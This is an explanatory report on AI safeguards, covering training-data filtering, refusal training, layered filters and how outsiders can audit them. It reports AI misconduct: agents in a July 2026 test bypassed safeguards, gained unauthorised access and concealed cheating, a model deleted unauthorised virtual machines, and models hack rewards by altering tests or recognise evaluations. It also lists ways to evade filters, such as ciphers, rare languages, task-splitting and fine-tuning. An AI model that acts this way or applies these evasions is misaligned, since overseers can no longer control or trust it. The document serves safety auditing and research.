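# Technical controls on AI risk from training data to deployment, and how outsiders can verify them

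## How an AI model is built, and what it means to verify a control

Technical controls on AI, which many writers call safeguards or mitigations, are measures that a developer builds into an AI model or places around it to reduce the harm it can do. Some controls prevent misuse, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Others limit the damage from malfunctions, as when a program stops an AI system from deleting files it should not touch. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, apply controls at every stage from the choice of training data to the daily operation of a product. They largely follow policies they wrote themselves, so governments, customers and researchers often have to rely on the company's own description of its controls. Verifying a control means checking that description against evidence.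 What evidence exists, and who holds it, depends on how the model is built.

### From training data to a running product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries. It divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages that overlap in practice. A language model like those behind chatbots goes through all of them.

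The developer of an AI model begins by collecting text from across the internet, deleting duplicates and filtering out material it does not want the model to learn from. At this stage, the developer can still keep the model from ever seeing, for example, detailed papers on making viruses more transmissible. Outsiders rarely see the resulting dataset, and companies usually disclose little about it, partly to protect trade secrets and security, though withholding this information can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work.

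Pretraining comes next. The model is a neural network, made of many connected simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A training program feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer can change the mix of data, the size of the network and the length of the run, but a mistake found afterwards is expensive to undo because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. This cost also keeps outside scientists from repeating the run to check it.

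During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. A tester always tests a particular checkpoint, and a later one sold under the same name may behave differently. Readers therefore cannot tell which model a test report describes unless it identifies the checkpoint.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably refuse any kind of request. Developers train it to refuse some requests during post-training. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may be based on human reviewers' ratings or, for mathematics and code, on an automatic check of the answer. Many recent models also learn in this phase to write a chain of thought, the reasoning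 text a model produces before it answers or acts. Company staff can inspect the training examples, the ratings and the full chain of thought, while outsiders see only the model's behaviour and whatever part of the reasoning the company chooses to display.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. In a capability evaluation, testers try to get the model's best performance at a task such as planning a cyberattack. In a safeguard evaluation, they check whether the controls stop someone determined to misuse the model. Both kinds of evaluation use red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for failures. The company can respond to a bad result by training further, adding controls or holding the model back. It also chooses which results go into the public document, often called a system card, that accompanies a release.

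The public uses AI models as part of larger systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Its developers can add classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and can replace them without retraining the main model. A user who gets a refusal cannot tell which component produced it.

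How a model is released determines much of what outsiders can check. In a closed-weight release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and offers access through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can monitor usage and fix faults, but outsiders can study only the model's outputs. In an open-weight release, anyone can download and examine the weights, but the developer can no longer recall them or stop users from removing the controls. Some models run only inside the company that made them, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders' understanding of these is particularly limited. Developers also keep changing released models through further fine-tuning and new filters, so any finding about a live product may become outdated.

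### Four claims about one filter

Suppose a company announces that it blocks dangerous questions about biology. It uses a classifier to score each question and stop those that seem to be requests for help with a biological weapon. The company may be claiming that the classifier exists, that it is running in the product, that it works, or that it covers every system that matters, but readers tend to assume all four.

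The easiest claim to establish is that the classifier exists. The company can show an auditor (an outside assessor who checks claims against evidence and a standard) its weights, code and training records, but these don't show that any user's question has ever passed through the classifier.

Evidence that the filter is running has to come from the live product. If an outsider with an ordinary account sends a dangerous question and gets a refusal, that isn't enough, because the main model may have learned to refuse the question in post-training and the filter could be switched off. A server log that records the filter's score for that question, with a version number matching the file the auditor examined, would show that the filter was running at that moment. But filters use extra computing power, which gives a company a reason to cut back on filtering whenever demand is high. The logs therefore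 need to span weeks, and the auditor needs some reason to believe that nobody chose which logs to show.

Testing the filter means trying to defeat it, as its adversaries would. Testers must give it dangerous questions, both plain and disguised, and count how many get past. They must also count the harmless questions it blocks, since a filter that blocked all biology questions would catch every dangerous biology question but be useless to a biology student. Bengio and colleagues list disguises that include Morse code, languages that are scarce in training data, and splitting one harmful task into several innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Splitting defeats any filter that scores questions one at a time, however accurate its scores are.

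Checking a control's coverage requires a list of every system that runs the company's models. The company may offer the same model through its chat app, its API, a cloud provider and versions that customers have fine-tuned, while also selling an older model and letting its own engineers use a newer one. If the filter catches 95% of dangerous questions but runs on only 80% of the traffic, it catches 76% of them overall if they are spread evenly. They won't be spread evenly, because a misuser who discovers an unfiltered route will send everything through it, and the filter will catch none of that person's questions. Only the developer has the full list of systems, so an auditor has to check the list it provides for omissions, for instance by comparing it with records of what the company's servers run.

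There is much less published evidence that controls work than that they exist. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the same international series, cites an analysis by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, a category much broader than controls on misuse. Only 36.3% came with any sign that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted as a check. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that tools without such checks can create a false sense of assurance. Assurance here means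 the degree of justified confidence a check gives to those who rely on it.

### Layered controls and their arithmetic

Every known control misses something, so developers stack several, a practice called defence in depth. A chatbot might combine a model trained to refuse harmful requests, a filter on incoming questions and a filter on outgoing answers, so that an attack does harm only if it gets past all three.

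The stack helps less if its layers miss the same attacks. The chance that an attack passes three layers is the chance that it passes the first, times the chance that it passes the second given that it passed the first, times the chance that it passes the third given that it passed both. If the layers fail independently, those conditional chances equal the ordinary miss rates and the product shrinks fast. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, the conditional chances rise towards one. The table gives the results for three layers that each miss 10% of attacks when tested alone.

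| How the failures are related | Calculation | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.1% |
| One attack in 50 beats every layer, the rest fail independently | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ | about 2% |
| Each later layer misses half of what reaches it | 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 | 2.5% |
| All three miss the same attacks | 0.10 | 10% |

The case to worry about in practice is the one where one attack in 50 gets past every layer. Each layer misses 10 attacks in 100, and 2 of those are universal, so it misses 8 of the other 98, which gives the figure 0.0816. A single trick that works on every layer, such as a cipher that neither the filters nor the refusal training covered, lets about twenty times as many attacks through the stack as there would be if the layers failed independently, although each layer tested alone still shows a 10% miss rate. Layers that a company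 trained on the same examples are likely to share such gaps.

Attackers look for inputs that get past every layer of a defence. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 update, cite research in which attacks built to break each layer in turn defeated a multi-layer defence. An auditor who receives a separate miss rate for each layer therefore cannot multiply them to get the failure rate of the whole stack. The useful figures are how often the whole stack fails and how much each layer catches of what the others miss.

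### What a clean test can show

A good stack should fail rarely, so measuring the failure rate of the whole stack takes many trials. Suppose testers launch *n* attacks and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that no attack succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the largest failure rate compatible with the result is the *p* for which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

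After 300 trials with no failures, the true failure rate may still be as high as 1%. The calculation that treated the three layers as independent gave a rate of 0.1%. To confirm by direct test that the rate is no higher than that, without assuming anything about how the layers relate, testers need to run about 3,000 attacks on the complete system with no successes. If one attack succeeds, the upper bound after *n* trials rises to roughly 4.7/*n*, and they need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that faced 100,000 misuse attempts a month would let through 100.

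The rule also makes test results look better than they are, because it assumes that the trials resemble future attacks. Testing 3,000 rewordings of one question reveals far less than testing 3,000 different ideas. Real attackers also adapt to what they meet, so their attempts are not random draws from a fixed pool. Bengio and colleagues add in the 2026 report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test that finds no problems may show only how the model behaves when tested. They also caution that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the team had little access or few resources.

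### How widely developers layer controls, and to what effect

Much of the industry now says it layers its controls. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frontier AI safety frameworks, which set out how they will test and restrict their most capable models. Several of these frameworks name defence in depth. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers increasingly deploy systems that combine refusal training with filters on inputs and outputs. Almost all leading models go through adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it to resist. Methods that inspect a model's internal computations, or prove properties of it mathematically, are little used in products. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models, including real-time monitoring, because their tests could not rule out that the models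 would help someone make a biological weapon.

The evidence that these measures work is much weaker. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report on prompt injection, which uses inputs crafted to get around a model's controls. The attack success rates that developers published fell slightly for models released between spring 2024 and summer 2025, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If each try were independent and equally likely to work, that would imply a success rate of about 7% per try, so even a low rate on single attempts gives little protection against a persistent attacker. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones may differ. Bengio and colleagues judged overall that the effectiveness of existing measures "remains uncertain". They attribute this to a shortage of shared metrics and of ways to evaluate safeguards in real use. The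 2026 report, which covers research up to December 2025, adds that there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks.

Later events have added to the doubt, especially about AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task by operating software themselves. In July 2026, agents running OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in September and found, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, that the agents had bypassed the test's safeguards, gained unauthorised internet and administrator access and concealed attempts to cheat. A single incident cannot measure how closely the failures of different safeguards are linked, but several failing in one episode fits badly with the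 assumption that they fail independently. The panel left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, called for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

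## Selecting and filtering the training data

Filtering the training data is the earliest control a developer can apply. It is useful alongside later controls because bypassing them does not give the model knowledge it lacks. However, the developer must choose a filter before pretraining begins, so gaps in it are hard to repair.

The procedure has six steps. The developer records where the data came from, defines what to exclude, builds a filter, measures its errors, trains the model on what remains, and tests what the model failed to learn. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) publicly documents the whole procedure. The researchers work at EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch with the same design but different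 filters, so they could trace differences in knowledge to the filtering. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

### Recording sources and defining what to exclude

A provenance record lists, for each part of the training data, the site or collection it came from, the date it was collected, and every program that changed or removed text. Without one, a developer cannot tell whether text from an excluded source entered the data by another route.

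The training data in *Deep Ignorance* can be traced in a few steps. O'Brien and colleagues started from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages that its makers had already filtered for quality. For the main phase of pretraining, they took about 500 billion tokens (409,935,485 documents) from a version of DCLM from which the AI company Zyphra had removed duplicates. A shorter final phase added 50 billion tokens. Half were web pages the model had not yet been trained on, and the rest came from named sources such as Wikipedia, academic papers and a question-and-answer site. Any of these sources can contain unwanted text, so the filter has to cover all of them.

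A developer needs examples to define what to exclude, but a research group does not want to collect real instructions for biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues instead used a proxy, WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both legitimate and harmful uses. Its makers also supplied 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects, which served as the definition of unwanted text, and 66,360 papers on general biology, which served as a sample of what to keep. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not address where a real product should set the boundary between the two.

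Drawing that line is partly a political choice. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, points out that the same methods can remove historical events or viewpoints from a model's knowledge. Outsiders can notice this only if the developer publishes what it excludes. But a list that is too detailed would point readers towards dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues published their filter's code but redacted the criteria for biothreat content in their prompts.

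### Building the filter and measuring its errors

Running a capable language model over 400 million documents would cost too much, so O'Brien and colleagues began with a keyword list. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the unwanted papers and then discard those that had little to do with biological risk. They kept a term only if the unwanted papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the two groups of papers. The final list had 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, which made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training set.

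A classifier could then examine the rest. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small model for sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other forms. The classifier scores a long document in chunks and rejects all of it if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold this low, weak evidence is enough to reject a document.

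They tested two main configurations. The strong filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This came to 8.42% of pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of documents in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Using both the keyword list and the classifier throughout required the most computation, adding about 0.83% to the amount needed for training.

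A filter can miss unwanted documents or catch harmless ones, so it needs two measures. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and precision is the share of caught documents that are unwanted. The keyword list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on a harder one, where more than half of the documents it caught were harmless.

Both figures probably overstate how well the keyword list works. About 36% of the documents in the harder test were unwanted, far more than on the open web, and precision falls as unwanted documents become rarer. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, so almost nine in ten of those the keyword list had flagged scored below 0.5. Recall is probably overstated because the web pages in the test came from documents the keyword list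 had already flagged, so the test could not include any that the list had missed.

### What the filtered models failed to learn

The original WMDP-Bio test offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Three language models that saw the answers without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. A model could therefore do well on the test with little knowledge of biology.

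They corrected for this in two ways. First, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. Second, they built a cloze test, which shows the model no options. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

| Filter | Corrected multiple choice | Cloze test | General knowledge |
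|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

The general-knowledge column gives scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing scores about 25% on all three tests.

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the cloze test. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, possibly because they had learned other ways to spot a likely answer. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering lowered scores only by leaving the model unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

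All of these models were weak for their time. The one trained on unfiltered data scored 43% on the corrected questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored about 65%. The experiment shows that filtering kept a small model from learning a body of facts, but not whether a much more capable model would work out the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

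### How much training it takes to undo the filter

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their models on the unwanted papers. Two passes through the collection took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Each step updates the weights on a small batch of text. Earlier methods of making models resist tampering had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000, more than ten times as long as the post-training controls in the comparison.

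The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles that contained no dangerous biology quickly undid it. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not improve their scores on biothreat questions, which is consistent with the knowledge being absent rather than suppressed.

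Overcoming this resistance by fine-tuning costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes close to 10 hours on a single advanced chip and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

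In some fields, most of the training data is freely available. Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn patterns in protein sequences, most of which are in public databases. They removed virus proteins and their close relatives from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but left them about as good at predicting other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for far larger models.

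Two attempts to go beyond filtering had opposite results. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, hoping that false information would be harder to overwrite than missing information. They found no convincing benefit, and the false papers often raised scores on the biothreat tests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with updates that made the model worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as it did after filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. If the same factor applied to a $50 attack, it would still cost only about $1,000.

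An assessor also cannot infer tamper resistance from the filter alone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports experiments, some on the *Deep Ignorance* models, in which the speed of relearning also depended on factors other than the information removed.

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it wasn't trained on if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every defence the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user with the same search tool could find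 the text without the model. A novice may still need help understanding it, though.

### Filtering single tokens and confining knowledge to removable parts

A document filter has to keep or drop each document whole, even a page about gardening with one paragraph on a dangerous toxin. Anthropic's 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering*, used a classifier on whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Rathi and Radford cite both studies in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) as evidence that a good document filter suppresses knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried to do better by filtering individual tokens.

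Rathi and Radford tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. A small classifier labels each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides because a word like "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. In the milder version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. The stricter version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker. With this version, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering.

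When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removed more tokens largely made up for a poor classifier if the model was big enough, but somewhat reduced performance on everything else.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, start from the assumption that some unwanted text will always get through. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and control which weights each example can change:

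- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe trains the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text changes any weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This also removes much of what the model learned from unwanted text that nobody labelled, because that text still tends to change mostly the reserved weights.

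Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model that learned English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Data filtering quickly lost its effect when it missed a few Spanish stories, while their method declined more slowly. They then used their method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either a narrow or a broad filter, but used about 6% more computation. Reversing the removal took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for broad filtering, compared with 13 million for a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

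Removable parts also allow a developer to offer different versions of one model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put each dual-use subject in its own module, so that a company could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off gave nearly the same pattern of abilities as filtering the data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable sections of an existing model. However, a developer that keeps the complete version still has the dangerous knowledge, and so does anyone who steals that version. An assessor would have to confirm which version the company runs for each user.

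### The cost to science, and why behaviour is harder to filter

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly". The strong filter removes any page that contains at least two of these terms, so it removes much ordinary medicine along with the dangerous material. Scores on general exams hardly drop as a result. A vaccine researcher would probably notice the missing knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test the models on that kind of work.

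Better classifiers can reduce this loss but not eliminate it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect, and proposes putting a marker before each hazardous sentence instead of deleting it. The model keeps the knowledge and learns in later training to refuse requests for it. Unlike filtering, this preserves the science but doesn't protect against people who hold the weights, who can still extract the hazardous knowledge.

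Defining the unwanted subject narrowly also helps. In one of the mid-sized protein models, Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter that removed only the proteins of human-infecting viruses with one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broader filter removed 42 times as many sequences but worsened the model's predictions for viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. The extra effect of broad filtering was larger in bigger models, so a developer cannot assume that the narrow filter will always be the better choice.

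Filtering controls what a model knows better than how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. These models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones, and they were easier to push into bad behaviour with a prompt full of examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact is precise and comes from few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request needs no precise information, and a model can pick it up from almost any text or from the prompt.

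Removing a subject could also make it harder to teach a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model trained with blanked-out tokens learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. Filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different parts of a removed field.

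### What developers say they filter

By August 2025 several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. A reader would need all four details to compare a company's filter with the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

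A developer can truthfully say that it filters its data for safety before it has built any filter for weapons-related biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model called Beam, lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

Makers of specialised biology models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. An outsider can test such claims by measuring how well the model handles the excluded viruses.

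### What an outsider can check

An auditor can use provenance records to check that the number of documents from all sources, minus the number the filter removed, equals the number available for training. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models trained on fewer documents than the unfiltered one but for the same number of tokens, so the training logs should show some repetition. If they show none, the training data included extra text. An auditor cannot use these records to detect a source that the company left out of both its list and its logs. Cryptographic proofs about training data are meant to close that gap.

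An auditor who has the filter's code can measure its recall independently, using documents the developer has never seen. The test should include unwanted material in forms the filter's builders may have neglected, such as lecture slides or other languages. Even a perfect score would not show that the developer ran the filter on all its data. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that giving auditors technical information, including code, improves assurance but increases the risk of leaks.

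A sample of the retained documents is more direct evidence, because it shows what the model could have learned from. Suppose an auditor draws 30,000 documents at random from a training set of 400 million, and expert reviewers find nothing unwanted. By the rule of three, as many as 3 in 30,000 documents (0.01%) could still be unwanted, or 40,000 across the full training set. That is more than the 24,453 papers O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore their models' missing knowledge. Web pages scattered through pretraining might teach a model less than a concentrated collection of papers, but the sample alone cannot rule out that tens of thousands of unwanted documents remain.

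The estimate also assumes that the reviewers recognise every unwanted document. If they miss one in five, the upper limit rises to 50,000. To lower it to 400, even with perfect reviewers, the auditor would have to check about 3 million documents and find none unwanted, which is far too many for experts to read. A classifier could read them, but if it resembled the one the developer used, it would tend to miss the same documents.

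An auditor can learn more by sampling more heavily from documents that are more likely to contain unwanted text. If the developer used a keyword list like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, about 34 million of the 400 million original documents would have contained two or more listed terms and gone to a classifier for review. If the auditor sampled 30,000 of the documents the classifier approved and found none that were unwanted, the auditor could estimate that at most about 3,400 unwanted documents remained in that group. The auditor would still need a separate sample of the documents that skipped the classifier, where the likely problem is dangerous content in wording the list doesn't cover.

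An assessor who tests the finished model doesn't have to rely on the company's records, but low scores on dangerous biology don't prove that filtering worked. The model may be weak in general, or post-training may have taught it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues could compare each filtered model with an unfiltered version, but a company is unlikely to train one at full scale just for an audit. An assessor can instead ask for the checkpoint saved at the end of pretraining, before any refusal training, and compare its scores on dangerous biology with its scores on related subjects.

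Fine-tuning can also help show whether a company filtered its data. *Deep Ignorance* found that fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text restored suppressed knowledge in models with circuit breaking but not in filtered models. If a company claims to have filtered its data but the same fine-tuning quickly restores its model's knowledge of dangerous biology, the model probably learned that material in pretraining.

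## Training a model to refuse misuse and follow instructions

Data filtering can keep a model from learning about a subject, but it doesn't teach the model how to respond to requests. Post-training teaches it to answer a student's question about bacteria and to refuse to help someone use bacteria as a poison. Post-training mostly changes how the model responds, so any dangerous facts that got past the filter usually stay in the weights.

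### One request through post-training

Suppose a user asks how to grow a large quantity of the bacterium that causes anthrax. The developer wants the model to refuse this request but still tell a farmer how vets diagnose anthrax in cattle.

Training usually starts with example answers. Staff or contractors write a short refusal to the first question, a full answer to the farmer's, and replies to many other requests. A training program adjusts the weights to make each word of these replies more probable, as in pretraining but on far less text. The model quickly learns what a refusal looks like. It learns less about which requests to refuse, because the examples include only good replies and don't show how bad the alternatives are.

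Ratings provide that comparison. The model writes two replies to the anthrax question, a plain refusal and a refusal followed by a useful hint, and a reviewer picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any reply a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a reviewer prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If the plain refusal scores two points more than the reply with the hint, reviewers should choose it about 88% of the time.

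Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the model. Say the model writes ten replies to the anthrax question. Six refuse and score 1, while four help and score 0, so the average is 0.6. The training program makes the above-average replies more probable and the others less so. Many developers also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because a model trained on the score alone can learn to write text that the reward model rates highly but people dislike.

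Human ratings are slow and inconsistent, so developers also have AI models rate replies using written rules. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to a list of principles, and then a model uses the principles to choose between pairs of replies. In deliberative alignment, a related method from OpenAI, a model receives the anthrax question with the relevant safety policy and writes a chain of thought that applies the policy, followed by an answer. The developer keeps the good examples, deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to bypass them.

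Rare failures survive all this training because reinforcement learning relies on differences in score between replies. When all ten replies to a question are refusals, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If the model still helps once in a thousand attempts, a batch of ten will include a failure only about 1% of the time. But a misuser can keep trying until one attempt works.

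Adversarial training targets those failures. Red teamers search for versions of the anthrax question that get a harmful answer, and the developer adds them to the training set with the correct response. The training set also needs harmless questions that look similar, or the model may start refusing the farmer. To find out whether the training generalizes, testers have to try kinds of attack that were not in the training set. Real use can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and worked on the model's alignment.

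The same training methods also teach a model to stay within a user's instructions, and they sometimes fail at this too. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three numbered virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The model could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. A test that counts refusals of dangerous questions would not detect this failure.

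### Suppressing what the model already knows

Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge a model has already learned. The simplest method reverses the usual training step. It adjusts the weights to make hazardous text, such as text about making viruses more transmissible, less probable, while training normally on other text to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Other methods work on activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes text. They push the activations for hazardous text towards random values and keep those for ordinary text close to their original values.

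Circuit breaking applies a similar idea to harmful answers. The developer collects examples of them, records the activations they produce and trains the model until the same text produces unrelated activations. If the model then starts to write such an answer, its output tends to turn into nonsense. Circuit breaking can still work when a disguised request gets past refusal training, which depends on recognising bad requests.

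Further training often brings the knowledge back because these methods disrupt it more than they delete it. The model learned the material from many documents over a long pretraining run, so it is spread across many weights. A short unlearning run only has to make the output bad, and disrupting a few steps in the processing can do that. Training that repairs those steps makes the old knowledge usable again. That would explain why training on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*.

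Users of a closed-weight model cannot retrain it unless the company sells fine-tuning, so suppression may hold up well in these models. But the developer's later training can accidentally undo the suppression, so the developer should test it again on the final checkpoint, ideally after some harmless fine-tuning.

### Checking what the rewards teach

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score, including cheating. Getting the score without doing the task is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model can alter the tests that are supposed to check its program, and the grader may accept the result.

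A developer can look for such flaws before a training run by having an AI agent try to cheat on each task and removing tasks that have no honest solution. During the run, staff can read the highest-scoring attempts and compare the grader's scores with those from a stricter check not used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the stricter one stays flat, the model is probably learning to exploit the grader. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines on reinforcement learning that recommend several checks of this kind. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists agents and human reviewers who clean up the training tasks, graders that penalise attempts to exploit them, and limits on how often a model may recognise it is being tested before the run is blocked.

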